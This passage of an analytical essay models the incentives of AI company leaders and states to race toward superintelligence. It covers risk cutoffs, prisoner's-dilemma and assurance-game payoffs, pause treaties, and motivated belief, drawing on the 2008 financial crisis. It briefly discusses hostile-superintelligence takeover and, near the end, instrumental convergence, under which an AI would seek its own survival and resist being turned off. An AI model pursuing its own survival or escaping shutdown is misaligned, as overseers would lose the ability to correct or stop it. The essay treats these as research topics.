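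Jones also notes that rich people should be much less willing to gamble than poor people. Under his formula with γ at 2, someone who consumes 100 times the US average is so close to the ceiling on utility that they should refuse even infinite wealth if the risk of death is above about 0.07%. But the same person should accept a risk of about 25% to halve their death rate. This undermines the idea that billionaires are risking their lives for money, at least if they resemble the people in the model. They may be less risk-averse, a possibility Jones raises about entrepreneurs in his slides, next to the 33% result for log utility.

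### Launching now or later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets much higher cutoffs by assuming much longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day. People alive now have roughly 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

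The 97% cutoff is arithmetically correct but very sensitive to discounting, because nearly all the benefit comes from years that are centuries away. If the model used the 3% discount rate from Bostrom's later versions and nothing else changed, the cutoff would fall to about 44%.

Bostrom's more useful results concern how long to wait before launching advanced AI. Suppose that safety research reduces the remaining risk by 10% every year. Without discounting, people should launch immediately if the initial risk is 5%, wait eight months if it is 20%, and wait more than nine years if it is 50%. A 3% discount rate extends the last two delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years. The waits are longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress makes it mostly pointless.

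He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, though he says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Jones left delay out of his model but acknowledged that waiting for the risk to fall might be optimal. Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and, after correcting an error in the code in August 2025, found that some pause was best for certain settings.

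According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch date for advanced AI than people who are comfortable and secure. Powerful people tend to be wealthy, which gives them a reason to wait, but they are often also old, which gives them a reason to hurry. A rich, healthy 40-year-old has about as strong a selfish reason to wait as anyone.

Even an actor who should build has a reason to pay for safety. For the 60-year-old above, every percentage point of risk removed is worth about five months of life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar calculation for the United States. Its government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of his scenarios, the country should spend at least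 1% of its output every year on reducing the risk, even if it places no value on future generations. The average across his simulations is above 8%. These estimates depend on how much safety the money buys, which nobody knows. Jones's main case assumes that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the risk that spending can remove.

### When building a known danger is rational

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Grace considers more ordinary decisions than the single large one discussed so far. She argues that knowing a system is dangerous probably won't reliably remove the incentive to deploy it, even for people who care a lot about humanity.

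One of her examples is someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. They believe models will become an existential threat at some size, but think there is only a 1% chance that this one is big enough. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but value it less than ten times as much as their own career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, while calling off the project would be a huge loss. In another example, a client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client thinks such systems are gradually taking power away from people, but one purchase adds very little to the problem.

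Both people impose most of the harm on others, which makes extinction risk an externality, like factory smoke. If they also expect somebody else to go ahead regardless, they have even less reason to hold back. Neither has to be mistaken about the facts to reason this way, so this is a serious problem for Leake's view that the people speeding up the danger are confused. The comparison to eating sand works only if each mouthful is clearly bad for the person eating it.

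Grace adds that the harm may arrive decades after the decision, which matters a lot to a selfish person. Suppose an AI is certain to kill everyone in exactly 20 years. At a 2% discount rate, the 60-year-old loses only 16% of the value of their remaining life, while the 25-year-old loses 53%. If the AI also made those 20 years 20% better, the 60-year-old would come out slightly ahead. Yudkowsky and others fear a sudden takeover instead, and the self-interest argument is much stronger if they are right about the speed.

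### Bunkers and glory

The formula assumes that a catastrophe means certain death, but some actors may expect to survive one. If the actor would survive a share s of catastrophes and be no worse off than without AI, the cutoff becomes (V1 − V0)/(V1 − sV0). With s at one half, the 60-year-old's cutoff rises from 54% to 71% and the 25-year-old's from 25% to 40%. An actor who expects to survive every catastrophe unharmed has no selfish reason to refuse, whatever the risk.

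A bunker would be little use against a hostile superintelligence, as A. Nobody argued, but it might help with other dangers. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most things people can. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he thought governments everywhere would want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection. He added that using the bunker would be optional. Because the bunker was meant to protect the scientists from other people, the plan does not show that Sutskever expected to outlive a hostile AI.

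A protected elite also needs its guards and machines to keep obeying it. If power changed hands during the upheaval, visible wealth could make its owners targets. The Roman dictator Sulla, for example, had rich opponents killed and took their estates. But an actor's belief in this protection can affect the decision even if the belief is wrong, and people easily misjudge odds when the error suits them.

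Bostrom notes that a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, and suggests measuring risk by the expected share of the population that dies. That share matches the personal risk of someone with average chances of survival, but a person who expects to be among the survivors would see much less personal risk in the same catastrophe.

Some people may also want to be the one who builds superintelligence. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as possible personal reasons to hurry, but leaves them out of his calculations. Including them can raise the cutoff a great deal. If AI would not lengthen the 60-year-old's life, but being remembered as its creator would be worth as much to them as ten good years, their cutoff would rise from zero to about 34%.

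In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. His evidence is mainly the heroic tone in which Amodei ends his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is thin support for a claim about motives. Häggström had called speculation about other people's psychology "fraught" in his earlier paper.

The wish for a legacy can also make someone more careful, because extinction would leave nobody to remember them. If the 60-year-old values an existing legacy as much as 20 years of life, and only extinction would destroy it, the highest risk they would accept for 75 extra years falls from 54% to 37%. Appealing to a leader's place in history may therefore persuade a founder who has already achieved a lot to be more careful, but backfire with one who expects their main achievement to come later.

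### Gambling with other people's lives

If the real risk were 40%, a selfish 60-year-old would build and a selfish 25-year-old would refuse. But if the 60-year-old runs the company, the 25-year-old is exposed to the risk too. The cutoff is the highest risk a selfish person would accept, and it doesn't give that person the right to impose the risk on others.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who is waiting at an opening bridge and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everybody in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström observes that Altman, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, although Häggström is wary of resting a moral rule on such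 tiny probabilities.

Bostrom would answer that the passengers in his example are already dying. That is a fair reply to the taxi analogy, where the gain is only five minutes, but a surgeon still needs the patient's consent. Häggström accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would amount to a ban. In *Full speed ahead!* he instead asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

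Critics also doubt that real people want what the model assumes. Under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of life-years ignores this. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. Another commenter compared the paper's outlook to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying, and argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom said that he was working out what one moral view implies and does not endorse it as the whole truth. These criticisms seem right if the paper is taken as a guide for society, but they matter less for predicting what a selfish leader would do.

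The predictions may overstate how much risk people would accept. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He corrects for this with a mild adjustment from health economics. Without discounting, that adjustment alone implies that people would accept a 40% chance of death to double their remaining time. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if company heads are similarly averse to risk, the cutoffs in this kind of model are far too high and the self-interest argument is stronger than the calculations imply.

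A cutoff is also dangerous if an actor applies it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. At 2% per release, the cumulative chance of extinction passes 50% at the 35th release, and several companies are releasing models every year.

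## Why a danger shared by all competitors may not stop a race

A leader with no competitors can decide whether to stop by comparing the danger with the most risk they would accept, but a leader with competitors also has to consider how much of the danger would remain after stopping. If a rival would build the same system anyway, stopping gives up the prize and may reduce the risk very little.

### A race between two companies

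Suppose two companies each choose between racing and holding back. If only one races, it takes the lead and wins 100, while the other gets 0. If both make the same choice, they stay level and get 50 each. The people in charge of each company value their survival at S, in the same units, and a catastrophe leaves them with nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both companies hold back, 18% if one races and 20% if both race.

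| Expected value to a company | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.98 × (50 + S) | 0.82 × S |
| It races | 0.82 × (100 + S) | 0.80 × (50 + S) |

If the rival holds back, racing raises the prize from 50 to 100 but adds 16 percentage points of risk, so racing is worthwhile when S is below about 206. If the rival races, holding back gives up a prize of 50 and removes only two percentage points of risk, so racing is worthwhile when S is below 2,000.

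So when S is below 206, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both held back. With S at 100, each company can expect 147 if both hold back and only 120 if both race, but a company that races while the other holds back can expect 164.

Above 2,000, holding back pays whatever the other company does, and neither has to trust the other.

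When S is between 206 and 2,000, each company does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. With S at 1,000, a company whose rival holds back can expect 1,029 from holding back too and 902 from racing. If the rival races, it can expect 820 from holding back and 840 from racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the companies can keep racing even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

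Leaders in this middle range need not be reckless. With S at 1,000 and no rival, a leader would refuse to gamble for the whole prize of 100 if the risk of death were above 9%. Once a rival is racing, the same leader joins a race with a 20% risk.

### How much danger a second racer adds

The figure of 2,000 depends on a company removing two points of risk by staying out of a race that its rival has already started. If one racer is as dangerous as two, staying out removes no risk, and no value of S is high enough to justify it.

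| Danger if one races | Danger if both race | Racing always pays | Each does best by copying the other | Holding back always pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 20% | S below 206 | 206 to 2,000 | above 2,000 |
| 19% | 20% | below 188 | 188 to 4,000 | above 4,000 |
| 20% | 20% | below 172 | above 172 | never |
| 18% | 18% | below 206 | above 206 | never |
| 11% | 20% | below 444 | never | above 444 |

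Raising the danger from a lone racer makes racing less attractive while the rival holds back, so the prisoner's dilemma covers a smaller range, but it also makes restraint less useful against a rival who races. Lowering the danger when both race only makes restraint less useful against a rival who races. In the last row, each racer adds nine points of risk, and the assurance game disappears. Each company's best choice then doesn't depend on what its rival does.

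*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds a similar split in a game about letting AI systems improve themselves. When the two sides' risks add up, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher one makes going ahead harmful even to the side that does it. When the risks don't add up at all, that higher risk produces an assurance game. Real risks probably fall somewhere in between. If the danger comes from the first superintelligence that somebody gets wrong, one racer may be nearly as dangerous as two, but the risks of accidents that either company could have independently would roughly add up.

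*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that one racing country creates as much danger as two. In its model, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does if the expected harm from catastrophe is less than (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A and B are the values of arriving first and second, and x is the chance that a cautious country beats a racing one. If arriving first is worth 100 more than arriving second and x is 20%, the limit is 30. Above the limit, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, however terrible the catastrophe, because a country that held back alone would not reduce the danger. The report acknowledges that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

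*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race becomes an assurance game at a lower risk of catastrophe than many people might expect. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. Fear of losing to a rival does not affect this threshold, which depends only on what a company should do once its rival has stopped. But a company that fears defeat more needs more trust in its rival before it holds back.

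### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of this work builds on. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

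A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is the range of possible skill, e is enmity (how much a team hates losing compared with a disaster), and n is the number of teams. If μ is 1 and teams hate losing as much as a disaster (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

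More information can make the race worse. If the two bitter rivals each learn their own skill level, or both levels, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team has more reason to cut corners if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the related effect named in its title. In its game, the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every round, but once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, two players who always make that choice end up worse off than two who never do.

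Armstrong's bitter rivals are equivalent to companies with S at zero, because they consider losing as bad as dying. The most alarming results in the 2013 model therefore describe people whom the self-interest argument has not persuaded. They don't show what happens when competitors fear extinction far more than defeat.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous fear of catastrophe may make no difference. Two players are close to deploying AGI, which is worth V to whoever deploys it first and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. The player who deploys first can therefore expect

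πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the player who lets the rival go first can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I. For example, if V is 50, I is 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, πV is 40 and deploying first is better.

| | D = 200 | D = 1,000 |
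|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −10 | −170 |
| Let the rival deploy | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 30 | 30 |

Raising D, the harm from a catastrophe, from 200 to 1,000 makes both choices worse by the same amount. With these figures, a player will therefore rush to deploy any AI worth more than 12.5 in either case. But with D at 200, deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With D at 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

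The size of the loss cancels completely, but its probability still matters a little because deploying an unsafe AI wins no prize. Deploying an AI worth 50 first would stop being worthwhile if its chance of being safe fell below 20%.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that somebody will deploy the AI at that moment anyway. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a player who waits can expect peace to continue, so the threshold for a first strike rises with D and has the same formula as the threshold for a positive expected value from AGI. In Tan's model, more time for research also makes AI safer, so if one player's waiting delayed the first deployment, it would reduce the risk and the loss would no longer cancel out.

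Both players must also be equally likely to get the AI right. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%, going first also reduces the expected loss from catastrophe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With D at 200, the premium is worth 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if its AI were worth nothing. With D at 1,000, the premium is worth 100. Warning such a player about the danger therefore makes it hurry. Company heads who say they must build AI before China does are making a similar argument. The premium is negative for a player who thinks the rival is more careful, but few leaders seem to think that about their rivals.

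In the model, both players also lose equally in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize. If the loser would get 40% of the prize, the threshold for going first rises from 12.5 to 62.5, and with an even split neither player has a reason to go first. If the losses were unequal, part of D would remain in the comparison, but Tan does not work out this case.

Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but this doesn't follow from the algebra. By definition, deploying an AI in the suicide region is worth less than having nobody deploy one. In the example, a player who is sure the rival will wait gets 0 from waiting and −10 from deploying. The suicide region is therefore an assurance game, and a larger D widens the range in which a trusted agreement would hold. Tan's result applies to races already under way, where each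 player assumes the other will deploy. In those races, it is a serious objection to the self-interest argument, because a leader who fully accepts the danger can still be right to deploy.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind and changes the payoffs in three steps. Only how the payoffs rank matters.

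| Payoff to one side | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first reduction reflects the risks of AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability, and the loss of time for safety research. Testing a model for danger also does little for a company that could not stop if the model failed. The doubts about the prize concern whether the winner could dominate everyone else. Dominating them might take a very large lead, and rivals could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centres. Cooperation could also bring benefits of its own, such as joint work on safety and a lower risk of war.

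The dangers of racing make the prisoner's dilemma worse here, but racing remains the better choice whatever the other side does. Doubts about the prize produce a tie, and only the gains from cooperation turn the race into an assurance game. This analysis may understate the paper's case because it subtracts the danger only when both sides race, although a lone racer could kill everyone too.

Even in the last row, a side whose rival races gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to and that racing makes others more likely to join in. In 2025 they did not think the United States and China were truly racing yet, partly because governments were investing fairly little in frontier AI. That is a reasonable point about governments, but it is less reassuring about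 companies that had been rushing out products to match one another since 2022.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race to build it also makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. This argument works well against someone who believes in both the power and the danger, but it does little to persuade a leader who doesn't believe in the danger.

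The two sides may also be unequal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a leading and a lagging state, assuming a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Both states pause if both fear the catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In other cases, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because the pause gives it a chance to catch up. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues expect restraint to become more likely as fear of AI grows, but their evidence of growing fear is mostly open letters, government actions and polls, which show concern more clearly than a willingness to give up a lead.

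Companies can also respond to each other over time, which can weaken the argument that "somebody else will do it". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is intermediate, they may race or may slow down to the pace of safety research. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

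A firm that pauses leaves its rival in control of the danger. The rival can no longer assume that stopping would be pointless, and it has its own future profits to protect. The same reasoning applies in the two-company example if one company can hold back first, visibly and in a way that is hard to reverse. The other company would then do best to hold back too if S is 1,000, but to take the lead if S is 100.

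### What an argument would have to change

Suppose that both companies value survival at 1,000 but think the dangers are only a tenth of the true ones. Each will race whatever the other does. Someone now persuades one of them that the true figures are 2%, 18% and 20%. That company would hold back if its rival did too, but its rival will certainly race. It can expect 840 from racing and 820 from holding back, so it keeps racing, and outsiders can't see that its leaders have changed their minds.

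Persuading both companies separately may not help either. If each thinks the other is still sceptical, each will expect a race and join it. They need something close to common knowledge, in which each accepts the danger, knows the other accepts it, and knows the other knows this. Abraham and colleagues therefore make a shared assessment of the risk a condition of cooperation between the United States and China. A joint briefing might do a lot to create this common knowledge, but a private briefing for one leader does little.

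Public statements help less than they seem to, because even a company that intends to race gains when its rival holds back. With S at 1,000, a racer's expected payoff is 902 against a cautious rival and 840 against another racer. Honest and dishonest companies alike therefore have a reason to praise restraint, and a rival cannot easily tell them apart by their statements.

The more a company fears the danger, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back. With S at 1,000, it should hold back if it sees at least a 14% chance that its rival will too. With S at 300, that chance must be at least 69%. Stronger arguments about the danger can therefore partly make up for weak inspections, and vice versa.

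*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Its draft treaty is designed for countries that have very little trust in each other. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, monitor those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Better algorithms could still make AI more capable on the permitted chips, so the treaty would also restrict research, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines the harder problem of verifying these limits on research. Under the kind of agreement it considers, companies could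 keep selling existing models but could not try to build better ones.

Inspections let a company learn whether its rival is keeping to an agreement while there is still time to react. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other notices. This seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learn how skilled their rivals are, choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what anyone does afterwards.

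Verification can also fail late in a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while neither side is close to AGI, but warns that if the side that is behind sees its rival about to succeed, it may rush out an unsafe system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so each year a secret project could reach the level where development was paused in less time. An agreement between two countries lasts only while each would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

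## Whether decision-makers believe warnings that threaten their position

Inspections and treaties mean little to a leader who doesn't think AI is dangerous. A leader who keeps building AI after hearing the warning may not have understood it, may have found it unconvincing, or may believe it and build anyway. These cases look much the same from outside but need different remedies. A clear explanation might be enough for a leader who didn't understand the warning. One who found it unconvincing needs better evidence, and one who believes it needs a reason to stop, such as proof that rivals will stop too.

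Better evidence may still fail to persuade a leader who holds a belief partly because it is comfortable or profitable. Such a motivated belief differs from a lie because the person sincerely holds it. Tobacco and oil companies publicly disputed dangers that their own scientists had described, but public denial doesn't reveal what an executive privately thinks. A convenient belief can also be correct, so AI isn't necessarily dangerous just because a chief executive profits from thinking it is safe.

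### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) reviews experiments in which people learned how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their opinion of themselves less after bad news than after good news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so it came from caring about the answer, not from being bad with numbers. In another experiment, people whose earnings depended on a future price tended to predict the price that suited them, even though they also earned money for accuracy.

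Bénabou's model explains how such a bias can spread. People work on a joint project and learn whether it is sound. While they wait for the outcome, they feel pleasure or dread about it. If the news is bad, each person can face it and stop working, or put it out of mind and carry on.

Suppose that, if everyone works, each person on a project gains 10 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is flawed. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from the person's own work and the rest from the others' work. Working also takes effort worth 1. The project initially has an 80% chance of being sound. People also feel hope or dread, worth a quarter of the gain or loss they expect. Then they learn that the project is flawed.

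If the others face the facts and stop, a person who stops too gets 0. A person who ignores the news loses 1 through effort, gains 2.5 from false hope and later loses another 2, for a total of −0.5, so facing the facts is better.

If the others ignore the news, everybody will lose 8 from their work. A person who faces the facts also suffers 2 of dread, for a total of −10. A person who joins in the denial escapes the dread, but loses 1 to effort and 10 later. People who habitually ignore bad news know this about themselves, so they are only 80% sure that the project is sound. They therefore expect to gain 6, which gives them 1.5 of hope and brings their total to −9.5, so denial is now better than facing the facts.

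| Total for one person after bad news | Others face the facts | Others are in denial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces the facts | 0 | −10 |
| Is in denial | −0.5 | −9.5 |

The pattern resembles an assurance game but has a different cause. Continuing the flawed project wastes 3 units of a person's own effort and money, whatever the others do. The others' denial only makes the truth more painful to know. Where optimism helps other people, as in a sports team, the effect reverses, and people surrounded by optimists find bad news easier to accept.

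Bénabou expects collective denial mostly around new, complex technologies that usually make money but have a small chance of ending in disaster, and among people who cannot easily leave. The AI race fits this description well. A company head who accepts the danger while rivals ignore it has to live with a threat that stopping their own work would not remove.

The model also suggests that a more frightening warning is not always more persuasive. With the figures above, worse news makes denial harder to keep up. But if people's fates are tied closely enough, or they started out confident enough, worse news can push a group that had been facing the facts into denial.

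In the model, a leader's mistakes hurt the staff much more than the staff's mistakes hurt the leader, so employees tend to copy the leader's realism or denial. This favours Leake's plan of explaining the danger to the few people at the top.

How people respond to a warning also depends on when it comes. Once they have committed their money, a warning mostly spoils their hopes, so they have a reason to silence whoever brings it. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The same people would have gained by protecting whistleblowers before the bad news came.

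This shows how denial could spread among fairly reasonable people, but doesn't show that it has. Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole company or market, and he relied on case studies of NASA, Enron and the banks that failed in 2008.

### What bankers did with their own money

The 2008 financial crisis is a good test because many of the people involved had their own money at stake, and public records show what they did with it. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitization. Many people later assumed the bankers had known the securities were bad and sold them anyway.

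Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether bankers saw the housing crash coming by looking at the bankers' own homes. They took 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, mostly from the attendance list of an industry conference in January 2006, and traced every property they had owned. They did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more.

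They did neither. Cheng and colleagues focused on homeowners who bought another home or moved to a more expensive one, because people often buy a first home for family reasons.

| Such purchases per 100 homeowners | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Stock analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the 2005 gap between managers and analysts was statistically significant, but the gap between managers and lawyers was not. The managers were most aggressive in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger than in New York. Their trading between 2000 and 2010 also did worse than the analysts', when each group's results were measured against keeping the homes it started with.

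These managers had more information about mortgages than almost anyone, and they put their own money into housing during the boom. Those who worked for firms that issued or sold the securities did worse than those who worked for investors. We would expect this if people tend to believe what suits their interests, but optimists may also be more likely to take jobs selling mortgage securities. The managers' incomes had risen sharply, which could explain some of the purchases, and Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether any of them had hedged by betting against housing in other ways. They also acknowledge that a perfectly rational person might have missed the bubble.

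Other research that Bénabou cites found that analysts at firms issuing mortgage securities understood fairly well what would happen to them if house prices fell. But the analysts thought a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had started to drop across the country. An AI executive could similarly agree that a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone and still consider one too unlikely to worry about. Explaining the consequences again would not change that estimate.

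Bank chief executives also lost money in the credit crisis. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied the chief executives of 95 banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. By the end of 2008, they had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three quarters had reported no share sales, and a search of their filings found no hedging.

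Banks whose chiefs had more money at stake also did worse. When a chief's stake was larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure varies, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less during the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these chiefs took risks that they expected to benefit shareholders and themselves. This counts against the self-interest argument, because making the leaders share in the harm did not make them careful, and could not while they thought the harm unlikely.

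Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that the executives' final losses must be weighed against their earlier gains. The head of Bear Stearns held shares worth $963 million at their peak and received $61 million for them when the bank collapsed. But between 2000 and 2008, the bank's top five executives had taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and their counterparts at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both teams took out more than their holdings had been worth in 2000. They could keep early gains even if disaster came later, so they had a reason to take too much risk.

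Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold everything. Their objection leaves the main finding in place, but it shows that incentives and mistaken beliefs can work together. An executive who earns a bonus every year for ignoring a risk has little reason to look at it closely. An AI founder can likewise enjoy years of wealth and fame before any catastrophe, although extinction, unlike bankruptcy, would take everything the founder still had.

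The crisis counts against the most cynical version of the class-interest model, in which insiders understand the risks they are taking and expect others to bear the losses. It fits a version in which people's jobs influence what they believe. If AI executives resemble these bankers, most are probably sincere when they say the danger is manageable, but their sincerity is weak evidence that they are right.

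### Greenspan's shock and Prince's dance

Alan Greenspan, who ran the US central bank from 1987 to 2006, had generally trusted banks to police their own risks. On 23 October 2008, he told a congressional committee that he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" because lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. He agreed that he had found a flaw in his view of how the world works.

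Greenspan's view was close to the liberal-market model. It assumed that banks wanted to survive and would recognize what threatened them, but they didn't recognize the threat. Defenders of the model can point out that he changed his mind when the evidence became strong enough, but that evidence was the disaster itself, which would come too late if the warning were about extinction.

Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, seems to have seen more of the danger beforehand. In July 2007 he told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, not mortgages. He left Citigroup that November after it announced huge losses on mortgage securities.

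His remark fits Marx's account of competition quite well. A bank that stopped making risky loans would have lost clients to banks that continued, and its chief might have lost his job before the crash proved him right. Prince also made much the same request as the Staffordshire potters. Hank Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* that Prince asked regulators at a dinner in June 2007 whether they could order the banks to take fewer risks.

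Prince expected trouble, but he may not have expected the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. A leader can be convinced that a risk exists, unconvinced that it is very large, and unwilling to act alone. Whether such a leader "believes" the warning has no simple answer.

### Ignorance and motive among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought AI that could outdo the best human scientists was too far off to worry about. Many knew little about the arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.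 Only 21% knew much about it, and 63% had at most heard of it.

Respondents who knew the least about AI safety research tended to be the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing this research.

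Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought AI risks were overstated, so the link offers little encouragement to anyone who wants to persuade the powerful. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, could produce part of the link by themselves, because they know the terms from their work and were much more worried than everyone else.

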